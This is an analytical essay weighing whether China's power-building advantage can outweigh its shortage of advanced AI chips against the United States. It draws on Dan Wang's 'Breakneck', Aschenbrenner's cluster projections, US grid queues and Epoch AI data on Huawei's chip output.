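# Can China's "engineering state" outbuild the United States on AI infrastructure?

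## Dan Wang's contrast between an engineering state and a lawyerly society

Companies train and run advanced AI models in data centres, large buildings full of specialised chips. The industry usually measures a data centre's size in gigawatts or H100-equivalents. Gigawatts measure how much power a site can draw, and one gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. H100-equivalents measure computing power, or compute. One unit is the capacity of a single H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia, so a newer chip that does twice the work counts as two. A data centre needs chips, electricity, a building and money, and a shortage of any one limits how much of the others can be used. A country with enough chips to fill ten gigawatts of data centres, but spare electricity for only five, can run five.

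Whether China can outbuild the United States on AI therefore depends on which input each country runs out of first. Many people now say that for the United States it will be electricity. Chris Wood, head of equity research at the bank Jefferies, told Fortune (2026) that the country has a "massive energy bottleneck" while China has practically unlimited cheap energy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that China could outbuild America on power plants and computing clusters. The best-known explanation of why China would be so much better at building comes from Dan Wang, a Canadian writer now at Stanford's Hoover History Lab. Wang worked in China as a technology analyst from 2017 to 2023 and became known for his long annual public letters about the country. His book *Breakneck: China's Quest to Engineer the Future* came out in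 August 2025.

### The thesis of *Breakneck*

In *Empire of Engineers*, an extract from his book, Wang (2025) calls China an engineering state, "building big at breakneck speed", and the United States a lawyerly society, "blocking everything it can, good and bad". He wants these terms to replace "socialist" and "capitalist", which he thinks describe neither country. China, though called socialist, detains union organisers, taxes lightly and offers a thin safety net, while the United States, though called capitalist, regulates heavily and redistributes a good deal.

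Wang starts with the backgrounds of each country's leaders. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping promoted engineers to counter the chaos of the Mao years, and by 2002 all nine members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest body, had trained as engineers. Hu Jintao, the general secretary that year, had studied hydraulic engineering and spent a decade building dams. Xi Jinping studied chemical engineering, and in 2022 he brought executives from the aerospace and weapons industries into the wider Politburo. Many American leaders trained in law instead. Arnold Kling, reviewing the book for Econlib, quotes Wang's figures: five of the last ten presidents attended law school, at least half of Congress has law degrees in any given year, and every Democratic nominee for president or vice-president from 1984 to 2020 went to law school.

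Wang's favourite example of what engineers can build is Guizhou, a mountainous south-western province that he crossed by bicycle. It is China's fourth-poorest province, but by the book's count it has 45 of the world's 100 highest bridges, eleven airports with three more under construction, five thousand miles of expressway and about a thousand miles of high-speed track. Wang treats its enormous data centres as part of the same achievement. Another of his favourite examples is high-speed rail. In 2008, California's voters approved a line between San Francisco and Los Angeles, and China started work on one between Beijing and Shanghai. China finished its line three years later for $36 billion, while California expects to open a first segment between 2030 and 2033.

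Wang argues from cases like these and measures very little. Even *The Engineering State*, a sympathetic review in American Affairs, found that the book lacks hard data on what engineers in government change. The cases are also selective, as Wang partly admits when he writes that the engineering state cares mostly for monuments and that it isn't advisable to drink the tap water anywhere in China, including Shanghai.

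Wang's book also describes the harm done when China's leaders applied the engineering approach to people. In the interview Statecraft's *Leninist Technocracy with Grand Opera Characteristics*, he describes how Song Jian, a mathematician who worked on missiles, persuaded the leadership around 1980 that it could control population as firmly as a missile's path. Officials then enforced the one-child policy with more than 300 million abortions, by the health ministry's count, and mass forced sterilisation. Wang himself lived through the zero-Covid policy, under which the authorities confined Shanghai's 25 million people to their apartment compounds for about eight weeks in 2022. He says each tightening followed logically from the one before, until the whole policy collapsed.

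Wang does not recommend China's system. "China needs lawyers," he writes, meaning that its people need some way to refuse the state's plans for them. He told Jason Bordoff of Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy in October 2025 that the United States should not become like China in order to build. He would instead copy Spain, France, Denmark and Japan, which build good infrastructure far more cheaply than New York does and without violating anyone's rights.

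### What the 2025 letter adds on AI

In his *2025 letter*, Wang writes that superintelligence "will demand a superload of power", and he thinks China, unlike America, has prepared for this. By his figures, China had a third of America's generating capacity in 2000 and more than two and a half times as much in 2024. The energy think tank Ember puts China's 2024 capacity at about three times America's, according to The Daily Star, so Wang's ratio is if anything low. The gap in electricity actually produced is narrower, a little over two to one, because these figures are for nameplate capacity, the most that plants can produce at any moment, and solar panels often produce less.

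Wang writes that America has done "a superb job" of building data centres, which fits poorly with his account of a society that blocks everything it can. He doubts that the lead will last, because Donald Trump's dislike of wind turbines has closed off one source of new power and Trump has let China buy chips close to the best. Wang also worries about how AI will be used once the data centres are built. In his view, American labs have no serious plan for getting AI into ordinary use, whereas Beijing has set targets for deploying it and Chinese firms are putting it into robots and production lines.

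Wang concludes that China might do better "when compute is no longer the main bottleneck" if the United States fails to build more power, revive its manufacturing and get companies and workers to use the technology. This implies that compute is the main bottleneck for now, and Wang had told Bordoff a few months earlier that America leads in compute because it has the advanced chips. Wang does not forecast in the letter that China will have the larger stock of AI computing power.

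Some of Wang's critics reject even his conditional claim. Stephen Grenville of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, surveyed the American reaction to *Breakneck* and found the economist Tyler Cowen the least willing to concede anything. Cowen expects America's lead in AI to be decisive and thinks fossil fuels will supply all the energy it needs.

Wang disputes the idea that a lead in AI could be decisive at all. Silicon Valley calls such a lead a "decisive strategic advantage", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where it means a technological lead large enough for complete world domination. A lab might gain one by building an AI that cripples an enemy's military command, or one that improves itself so fast that nobody else can catch up. Wang thinks this belief explains American policy on chips. If somebody is going to win outright within a few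 years, it makes sense to deny China advanced chips now, even though this pushes Chinese firms to develop their own.

Wang counters that Chinese models trail American ones, but not by years. A large share of the world's AI researchers took degrees at Chinese universities, and some may go home. If an American lab reached superintelligence, Chinese labs would probably follow soon after, and America would lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb. He also dislikes how the idea affects people's thinking, because those who expect the next two years to decide everything neglect problems that take ten years to solve.

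The weak point in Wang's argument is how fast AI might advance. He concedes that the argument fails if the advantage is "decisive immediately", and he cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who imagined a system going from ordinary to overwhelming in weeks or hours. On that view, a lead of a few months would be enough. By comparison, America's monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years. Wang offers reasons to distrust such scenarios, chiefly that they set infinite gains against infinite losses and leave no way to weigh them, but he gives no direct argument that the takeoff would be slow. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, a column prompted by Wang's letter, argues that the answer also depends on whether one thinks the two countries are in an existential struggle.

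Wang prefers to talk about "winning the AI future" rather than winning a race, because a race has a finish line. He means building good models and spreading them through the economy over decades. This longer time frame affects how to judge which country is outbuilding the other. If the contest ends in two or three years, the outcome depends almost entirely on the chips already installed, and a power station that opens in 2032 comes too late to matter. Over fifteen years, power stations and factories matter much more, as does whatever chip industry China has managed to build under American restrictions.

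### Is China simply at an earlier stage?

Critics of the book have mostly challenged its general thesis. The economics blogger Noah Smith, who liked it, asks in Noahpinion's *Book Review* how to tell rule by engineers from the ordinary behaviour of a country catching up. A poor country with no highways or steel mills gains from building almost any of them, so it loses little by building them in the wrong order. As it grows richer, the returns fall, and the choice of project and the rules for choosing matter more. Lawyers are good at rules, so perhaps every successful country passes from engineers to lawyers, and the right comparison for modern China is America 75 years ago.

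Having many lawyers in government has not always stopped the United States from building. Lawyers filled the government that built the railways, and the lawyers around Franklin Roosevelt ran the largest building programmes the country had seen. From the 1920s to the 1960s, America's share of world manufacturing was about as large as China's is now. Santi Ruiz, the host of Statecraft, made a similar point to Wang, saying that Congress had far more lawyers in the late nineteenth century, when the country was laying track everywhere.

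Wang replies that the lawyers changed. Until the 1960s, ambitious American lawyers learned the trade by arranging deals, such as the bond issues that paid for railways. After the backlash against pesticides, highways through city neighbourhoods and the Vietnam War, students at Yale and Harvard set out to sue the government instead. Wang takes this history from Paul Sabin's book *Public Citizens*. The history is persuasive, but it undermines a good part of his thesis. If lawyers in power built dams in 1935 and stopped highways in 1975, the number of lawyers at the top explains very little, and the explanation must be what the law let people do and what lawyers wanted from it.

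A better reply for Wang is that France, Denmark and Japan, which he would like America to copy, are rich and still build, so wealth alone does not force a country to stop. But these examples do not support the case for engineers either. Smith points out that law graduates have traditionally staffed almost all of Japan's bureaucracy, and Japan has always invested more of its income than America has. Britain fits the theory even less well. Wang says in his letter that every problem of the lawyerly society is worse there, yet he told Ruiz that Britain is not a lawyerly society, because its prime ministers study politics, philosophy and economics at Oxford.

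Stage of development, then, probably explains some, but not all, of the gap between China and America. Wang expects China to still be an engineering state in fifty years because it has almost no tradition of limiting its rulers by law. He concedes that debt will slow the country, and that well-off city residents have already blocked some waste incinerators near their homes.

### Do engineers still run China?

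Engineers make up a smaller share of China's top leadership than they did two decades ago. *Engineers, Lawyers, and the Costs of 'Building'*, a critical essay in the Made in China Journal, cites a count by the China analyst Jonathon Sine, who found that engineers made up 70 per cent of the Politburo in 2002, 20 per cent in 2017 and 33 per cent in 2022. Xi's own credentials as an engineer are doubtful. He studied at Tsinghua University during the Cultural Revolution, when academic standards had fallen badly, and his highest degree is in Marxist theory. Wang conceded to Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast, that "one can question whether Xi is really an engineer".

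The timing of the fall in engineers' share of the Politburo weakens Wang's thesis more than the level of that share does. China opened the Beijing–Shanghai high-speed line, and much else, while the share was falling from 70 per cent to 20. If having engineers at the top made the country build, one would expect some slowdown in construction over those years.

Wang answers that many engineers of the 2002 generation never did much with their degrees, while those Xi promoted in 2022 had run programmes that launch rockets and build fighter jets. The Made in China essay interprets those promotions as a turn towards national security, and both readings may be right. The American Affairs reviewer says Wang cares less about degrees than about which profession can make policy with few constraints. That reading can be used to defend his thesis, but it makes it hard to say what evidence would count against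 it.

Sine, cited by Smith, argues instead that Leninism is what matters about China. A party that exists to plan and mobilise will build, and it will also tell many students to study engineering. Wang is closer to this view than his labels suggest. He calls the system a "Leninist technocracy" and describes it as a series of campaigns in which the leadership drags the population towards modernity. But Leninism can't fully explain China's results either, since the Soviet Union was also Leninist and had many engineers, yet achieved much less.

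### Local government, markets and debt

China differed from the Soviet Union largely because its firms competed and its local officials gained personally from growth. The Made in China essay argues that Wang's two labels obscure this. Chinese local governments can assemble land quickly and pay for projects with state-backed credit, and people who lose their homes have little chance of challenging the compensation in court. Within the United States, some states and cities approve projects much faster than others.

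Wang explained the Communist Party's promotion system to Ruiz better than any critic has. The party's Organization Department keeps a file on every governor and mayor. For years, officials who delivered high growth and few protests could expect promotion, and building an airport raised growth immediately by creating construction jobs. The party also posts leaders away from their home provinces, and officials with only a few years to make an impression in an unfamiliar place tend to build things like bridges. Xi has since dropped the hard growth targets, though specialists disagree about the results. This is the most convincing explanation Wang has given for why China builds, but it doesn't depend on officials being trained as engineers.

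In his 2025 letter, Wang calls competition between firms probably the most underrated part of the Chinese system, and says it is so fierce that it eats up everyone's profits. In *How China Builds*, a review of Wang's book for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Melanie Sisson (2026) took from the book the lesson that governments of engineers or of lawyers have only limited control over societies this large and complicated, which is rather at odds with the book's title.

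Wang agrees with his critics that China's debt is a problem, but they disagree about how serious it is. The country's railways and bridges carry so much debt that they drag on growth, and when Beijing moved against indebted property developers in 2021, it set off a slump that has hurt the whole economy. Wang treats the debt as a drawback of a system that mostly works, while the Made in China essay treats it as a sign that officials cannot tell a good project from a bad one until the debt comes due. The essay warns against mistaking "a capacity to spend for a capacity to allocate wisely".

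Wang lost patience with only one published criticism. *Lawless State Capitalism Is No Answer to China's Rise* (2025), by the law professors Curtis Milhaupt and Angela Zhang in Project Syndicate, calls the contrast between engineers and lawyers a "false dichotomy", arguing that law is a crucial part of how American capitalism works. Wang complained in his letter that they had ignored the book's contents and suspected that they had not read it. He objected less to the argument itself, and told Bordoff that nobody can create companies worth trillions of dollars without some legal protection, citing Apple and Nvidia.

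## The case that China's electricity supply will let it outbuild the United States

### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner made the case for China in 2024, a year before Wang's book came out. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he projects the size of the clusters, or groups of linked chips, on which companies train their largest models. Training compute had been growing a little over threefold a year, or tenfold every two years. He estimated that the cluster behind OpenAI's GPT-4, which finished training in 2022, used about 10,000 H100-equivalents and 10 megawatts of power. At that rate of growth, the largest cluster would need 1 gigawatt (GW) in 2026, 10 GW in 2028 and 100 GW in 2030. The 2030 cluster would hold 100 million H100-equivalents and cost more than a trillion dollars.

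A 100 GW cluster that ran all year would use 876 terawatt-hours (100 GW times 8,760 hours). American power stations produce about 4,250 terawatt-hours a year, so the cluster would take 20.6 per cent of the country's output, compared with roughly 9 per cent of China's.

Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that American export controls on chips had not settled the contest, though most people thought they had. Chinese factories could now make 7-nanometre chips, which are several generations behind the best but match the process used for Nvidia's A100, the chip on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4. He estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B, a 7-nanometre AI chip, gave two to three times worse performance for the price than its Nvidia equivalent, and thought China could make up the difference by spending more. If chips do not hold China back, the limit on the largest clusters becomes "industrial mobilization",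 above all the 100 GW of power. China had built about as much generating capacity in a decade as the whole United States possesses, while American projects were held up in environmental review. He therefore saw a clear way for China to compete, which was to "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms".

In Aschenbrenner's argument, stealing American algorithms matters as much for China as building clusters. He credits better algorithms with at least half of AI progress, and he expected that within a few years the American lead in them would be equivalent to having a cluster ten or even a hundred times bigger. If so, a China with twice America's compute would still be well behind unless it stole the algorithms, which he thought would be easy because American labs guarded them so badly.

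His prediction also depended on China's leaders deciding to compete, "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any mental work a person can). He allowed that they might prove incompetent, or might see AI as a threat to the party and stifle it, though he would not have counted on either.

The argument is weakest on chips. Aschenbrenner admitted that nobody knew how many 7-nanometre chips China could make, and it is still disputed whether they have proved good enough. His main reason for ranking chips below power was that AI used less than a tenth of the most advanced output of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. American companies could therefore order many more, but this does little for China because the export controls are meant to keep such chips away from it.

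Aschenbrenner did not expect America to lose on power either. He wrote that the barriers to building there were "entirely self-made", and he proposed using natural gas and speeding up permits. The Marcellus and Utica shale fields around Pennsylvania already produced enough gas to generate nearly 150 GW continuously. Forty drilling rigs could add enough wells for the 100 GW cluster in under a year, and the power plants would cost about $100 billion, a tenth of the cluster's price. He thought the turbines would be harder to get than the gas, but that a large plant could still be built in about two years. He also wanted exemptions from federal environmental review and federal powers to push through transmission lines.

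All of this assumes a short race rather than the decades-long contest Wang describes. Aschenbrenner thinks a superintelligence lead of a year or two, perhaps even months, would be militarily decisive.

Clusters have grown more slowly than Aschenbrenner projected. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, reports in *AI energy use* that the record for the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is growth of about 2.3 times a year. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) expects a frontier training run to need about 10 GW by 2030, a tenth of Aschenbrenner's figure. But Ostrovsky calculates that all American AI data centres combined could need 100 GW by then if present trends hold, so 100 GW is still a useful yardstick for a country's whole AI industry.

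### How much more power China is adding

China added 543 GW of generating capacity in 2025. At that pace, it would add as much capacity as the entire United States has, about 1,300 GW, in two and a half years. Wind and solar made up 434 GW of the total, according to Tech Trenches' *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*, while the United States added 53 GW of large-scale generation and storage.

American AI companies often cite such comparisons when they lobby for faster building. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told policymakers that China had added over 400 GW to its grid in a year, compared with several dozen in the United States. These figures are nameplate capacity, the most that plants can produce at once, but a data centre needs power day and night. To compare what the new plants can supply, one has to multiply the capacity of each type by its capacity factor, the share of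 its nameplate that it produces on average. The table does this with typical recent values for each country.

| Added in 2025 | Nameplate (GW) | Capacity factor | Average output (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: solar | 315 | 13% | 41 |
| China: wind | 119 | 23% | 27 |
| China: coal, gas, hydro, nuclear | 109 | 50% | 55 |
| **China, total** | **543** | | **123** |
| US: solar | 27 | 25% | 7 |
| US: wind and gas | 11 | 45% | 5 |
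| US: batteries | 15 | none | 0 |
| **US, total** | **53** | | **12** |

The gap between China's and America's 2025 additions shrinks from 490 GW of capacity to about 110 GW of average output. The ratio stays at about ten to one because the American additions were also mostly solar panels, along with batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it. At the 2025 pace, the United States would need about eight years to add 100 GW of average output, and China would need less than one.

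The Chinese total still overstates the increase in supply, because it counts everything the new plants could produce, and a new coal plant often replaces output from an old one. Growth in consumption is a better measure. David Fishman, a specialist in Chinese electricity, told Fortune (2025) that China adds more demand every year than Germany consumes in total. Germany uses around 500 terawatt-hours a year, an average of about 57 GW. American consumption has lately been growing by about 2 per cent a year, or some 10 GW. By this measure, China's growth is still between five and six times America's, though factories, homes and electric cars take most of it.

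China's spare capacity probably matters more than its new plants. Its coal plants total about 1,200 GW and run at roughly half their potential. If they ran at 60 per cent, China would gain 120 GW of average output without building anything, which is more than Ostrovsky's figure for all American AI in 2030. Some of that spare capacity is needed as backup for windless evenings. A national surplus also does not prevent local shortages. Much of China rationed power in 2021, and a drought in 2022 cut Sichuan's hydropower enough to close factories.

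Much of the surplus is also far from where most electricity is needed. The best wind, sun and coal are in the north and west, while most of the people and industry are near the east coast. China moves the power over ultra-high-voltage lines, which lose little on the way. One runs more than 3,000 kilometres from Xinjiang to Anhui and can carry 12 GW. Since 2022 the government has also tried to move computing closer to the power through a programme called "Eastern Data, Western Computing", which steers data centres to inland regions such as Guizhou, Gansu and Inner Mongolia. This works well for training, which does not need to be near users, but less well for services that must respond instantly.

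Power in those regions is cheap. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that local subsidies had brought the price for some large data centres down to about 5.6 US cents a kilowatt-hour, against about 9 cents for the average American industrial customer. The subsidies went only to data centres that used Chinese chips. But price is a small part of China's advantage. The larger part is that China has power available now, which American developers would pay a lot to get. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, puts power generation at about 7 per cent of what a data centre costs, so even free electricity would not make up for expensive or inferior chips.

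### Why American data centres wait

Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* explains that the United States is shorter of permission and equipment to connect to electricity than of electricity itself. Before a new power plant or data centre can join the grid, the grid operator simulates the hours of highest demand, works out which lines would overload and sends the developer an estimate for the upgrades. Operators take requests in the order they arrive. Requests cost little to make, so developers file speculative ones, or several for the same project, and have withdrawn 72 per cent of those made since 2000. Each withdrawal can force the operator to redo its calculations for projects later in the queue. The median wait for a power plant rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023.

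Data centres face a similar queue to connect to the grid. In October 2025, those seeking to connect to ERCOT, the Texas grid, had requested 143.5 GW, compared with Texas's record peak demand of 85.9 GW. Many of these requests are not for real projects, so the total is a poor measure of demand, but real projects still have to wait behind them. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, waits reached seven years, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a March 2025 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

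The strain is clearest in PJM, the country's largest grid operator, whose territory runs from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to promise to be available in a future year. In 2025 it could not buy enough promises to cover projected demand, and the cost rose to $14.7 billion, from $2.2 billion the year before. Meanwhile, many gigawatts of renewable projects had been in its queue for grid connection for five years or more. Works in Progress calculates that connecting 30 per cent of them would have cut the auction's cost by 63 per cent. That supports Aschenbrenner's complaint about self-made barriers, although he mostly meant environmental review, and this delay comes from the queue's rules.

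Aschenbrenner's remedy, natural gas, has run into a problem he partly foresaw. The United States has the gas, but manufacturers cannot make large turbines fast enough to meet demand. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a 2026 check of his predictions, reports that waits for the largest turbines have reached six years and that manufacturers had sold everything they could make through 2027. A plant that takes two years to build could therefore wait years longer for its turbine.

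In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to aim for 100 GW of new capacity a year, nearly double what the country added in 2025. That annual target, measured in nameplate capacity, equals the power Ostrovsky expects all American AI to draw in 2030. OpenAI would gain from public help with its power supply, so the target is better read as a request than as an estimate of need.

### Buying a way round the grid

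Four Epoch AI researchers think the worry is overdone. Epoch AI summarises their December 2025 essay, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, as "why power is less of a bottleneck than you think". Ostrovsky says American supply will "probably" keep up with data centres. American generation stayed flat for decades because demand was flat, and a company that can afford the chips can also afford to pay a lot for power.

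SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, estimates that an AI cloud earns $10–12 billion a year for each gigawatt. Opening a 400-megawatt site six months early is therefore worth about $2 billion, which would pay for a lot of expensive generators. In Memphis in 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI could at first draw only 8 megawatts from the grid for its data centre, so it installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines on the site and started work. Onsite generation usually costs more than grid power and is less reliable, and most companies see it as a temporary measure until they get a grid connection. But 62 per cent of data centres are now considering some form of it, according to Works in Progress.

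*Thoughts on the AI buildout* reports that the three largest turbine makers expect to sell about 100 GW of turbines over five years, for about $100 billion. If AI companies paid double, the extra $100 billion would equal twenty years of the makers' current capital spending, but would add only a few per cent to the cost of the data centres. That should be enough incentive for someone to build another factory, though it would take years to have much effect. Until then, a company that pays more to get a turbine sooner mostly takes it from another buyer. Buyers are already turning to smaller machines. *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026) reports that orders for onsite equipment are piling up at Caterpillar, which makes engines, and Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells.

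Solar panels with batteries avoid the turbine shortage and can save a good deal of gas, but replacing gas entirely is much harder. Panels that produce a quarter of their rated capacity on average need a rated capacity four times the load they serve, and today's batteries run down after a few hours, well before a winter night is over.

The cheapest source of extra power may be the existing grid. Operators size it for the few hours a year when demand is highest, and in 2024 Texas left 42 per cent of its capacity unused half the time. Ostrovsky reports that the grid could accommodate 76 GW of data centres if they cut their annual consumption by 0.25 per cent, by powering down when demand from other users peaks. That is equivalent to switching off completely for about 22 hours a year. Ostrovsky cautions that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy. A training run ties up thousands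 of chips, and their owners hate to leave them idle.

Companies can also split a training run across several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10 GW run across data centres built near 23 existing gas plants with spare capacity, linked by a network about 4,800 kilometres long. No single site would then need 10 GW, which is more than the capacity of the largest American power plant, about 7 GW.

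Epoch AI's researchers are right that nothing physical stops America from powering its AI industry, and Aschenbrenner thought so too. The researchers are less convincing about timing, because nearly every remedy either takes several years or depends on grid operators and data-centre owners changing their habits.

### Chips without power in late 2026

If power were already a tighter limit than chips, American companies should have chips they cannot plug in, and by autumn 2026 there was some evidence of this. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) describes internal Amazon emails obtained by Business Insider. Amazon expected about $5 billion worth of Nvidia's GB300 racks in August and roughly $3 billion worth a month after that. It was keeping some in warehouses because certain American sites could not power them. One team complained that it had no clear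 forecast of when it would install them all. Amazon called storing finished racks "best business practice".

The amount is modest for a company of Amazon's size. Such hardware costs roughly $30 billion per gigawatt, so the racks in storage would draw less than 0.4 GW even if they included every one due from August to October. Amazon already runs 13.9 GW of data centres in the United States and has another 44 GW in development, according to Long Yue's (2026) account of the same emails for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

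Long's article also contains evidence that chips are not easy to get. Amazon used to take ownership of racks only when they reached a data centre, but it now pays earlier because it fears losing Nvidia's chips to a rival. A company short only of power would have no reason to do that. The rent for a B200, a recent Nvidia chip, rose by about 40 per cent between January and mid-October, to $6.01 an hour. Long plausibly attributes the increase to a shortage of chips with access to power, but a general shortage of chips would have much the same effect.

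In a broader and more pessimistic forecast, Morgan Stanley's analysts expect American developers to have about a third less electricity through 2028 than they would need to run the chips that will be sold. Bryant quotes the analysts as saying that "there are more semiconductors being built than there are places to put them". Half of the large data-centre projects announced for 2026 had not broken ground by October. Lack of power was only one reason, along with shortages of labour and equipment, slow permits and local opposition.

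That shortfall will shrink somewhat as owners replace old chips. Epoch AI estimates that AI hardware becomes about 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year, so a site that replaced two-year-old chips with new ones could do nearly twice the work on the same power supply. Bryant notes that this would add to already huge capital spending. Owners would also need to be able to buy the newest chips.

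Even if Morgan Stanley is right and a third of the chips sold to American developers have no power, the other two-thirds would still be running. To match them over the same period, China would have to obtain at least two-thirds as many chips of the same quality as American developers buy, however much spare electricity it had.

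## The case that chips, not electricity, hold China back

China has so far obtained far less than two-thirds as much compute as the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which tracks AI chips worldwide using customs records and Chinese production data, estimates that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. An earlier count of large clusters, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), gave the United States about 75 per cent and China 15. The methods differ too much to show that China's share is falling, but neither estimate suggests that China is catching up.

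Spending is similarly lopsided. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts American investment in computing infrastructure at 1.4 per cent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, an annual rate of more than $400 billion. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire calculated that American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. He cited a Goldman Sachs projection that the ratio would reach nine to one by 2027.

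McGuire thinks Chinese companies spend so little because they cannot get the chips. In his view, China equals or surpasses the United States in everything else AI needs, including electricity. Low revenue may also be part of the reason. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they would probably spend less even if Nvidia could sell them any chip.

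### Why Huawei makes so few chips

China has trouble making either of the main parts of an AI chip. These are the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, and the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feed them data.

Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to use older machines and print the finest patterns in several passes, which is slower and more expensive. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, Epoch AI reports that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC's process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million, and Epoch AI expects this twofold advantage to last through 2030.

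SMIC also has to discard more of its chips than TSMC does. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that fewer than half of SMIC's 7-nanometre dies worked, compared with 90 per cent of TSMC's. The problem is worst for large dies, because each is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI calculates that at a defect rate where 70 per cent of 137-square-millimetre phone chips are free of defects, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre AI dies would be.

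Huawei has responded by making its dies smaller. Its best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the Ascend 950, its main chip for 2026, has two of about 400. A larger share of the smaller dies should work, but each does less computing. The 950 calculates about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, and Nvidia's current B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950.

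For now, HBM is the tighter limit. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls took effect around the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei will then depend on smugglers and on two Chinese manufacturers, CXMT and the much smaller XMC, which are only starting to make HBM in quantity. Of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, half use slower memory, only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM, and the rest use stockpiled or smuggled stacks.

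Those 1.5 million chips equal 880,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 per cent at the extremes of the estimate. If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, it would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 per cent of what Nvidia should be making by then.

More memory alone will not close the gap. In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and its chips do 2.7 times as much computation per gigabyte, for a combined lead of almost 200 to one. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's memory advantage to shrink to 11 times by 2028, but its advantage in computation per gigabyte to grow to nine times, which would still leave Nvidia ahead by about 100 to one.

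Forecasters have underestimated Huawei before. McGuire's extreme case in December 2025 was that Huawei would make 800,000 chips that year, double the highest public estimates. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many. But even McGuire's extreme case put Huawei's 2026 output at only 4 per cent of Nvidia's. That figure leaves out other suppliers. Cambricon and others also make AI chips in China, and Google designs its own in America.

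Aschenbrenner was nearly right that 7-nanometre chips would be two to three times worse value than Nvidia's. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's B300 does 3.4 times as much calculating per dollar as the better version of the Ascend 950, assuming the Ascend is priced at $20,000, and offers the same memory speed per dollar. But he was wrong that China could make up the difference by spending more, because Huawei cannot make enough chips at any price. His example, the Ascend 910B, was also poor evidence of what Chinese factories could do, because TSMC made the vast majority of the dies for the 910B and 910C, according to SemiAnalysis. Huawei had got round the export controls by ordering them through other companies.

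### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei has built one of China's larger AI data centres at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. The world's largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI, the successor to Musk's xAI. The table compares the two using Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and *Colossus 2*. The amounts per H100-equivalent are calculated from the totals.

| | Horinger, August 2026 | Colossus 2, June 2026 |
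|---|---|---|
| Land clearing began | October 2023 | February 2025 |
| First chips running | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Power for computing | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Power per H100-equivalent | 2.1 kW | 0.85 kW |
| Estimated cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | $79,000 | $32,000 |

Horinger has 7 per cent of Colossus 2's compute, and each unit of compute there takes about two and a half times as much power and money. To match Colossus 2 with Horinger's hardware, Huawei would need about 2.3 GW (1.112 million times 2.1 kW), plus more for cooling. That is less than half a per cent of the nameplate capacity China added in 2025, or about 2 per cent of what the new plants produce on average. Finding the chips would be much harder, because Colossus 2 has more compute than Huawei will produce in all of 2026.

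The same arithmetic shows why American companies, rather than Chinese ones, complain about power. If 72 per cent of Nvidia's 2026 output went to the United States and ran as efficiently as the chips in Colossus 2, it would draw about 14 GW, slightly more than the average output of all the generating capacity the United States added in 2025. Huawei's entire 2026 output would draw less than 2 GW if it ran as efficiently as Huawei's chips at Horinger.

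China's builders have not been faster in this case either. Horinger's buildings have taken about two years each, while Colossus 2 had its first chips running within eight months and passed a million H100-equivalents within sixteen. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave a different picture in November 2025, when he said that the Chinese "can build a hospital in a weekend", whereas an American AI data centre takes about three years from breaking ground (Paoli, 2025).

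The comparison favours SpaceXAI, which started beside an existing building and put its own gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi. Huawei may also have seen little reason to rush to finish buildings before it had the chips to fill them. But Colossus 2 is not unusual among the largest AI data centres, which Epoch AI finds go from empty land to operation in under two years.

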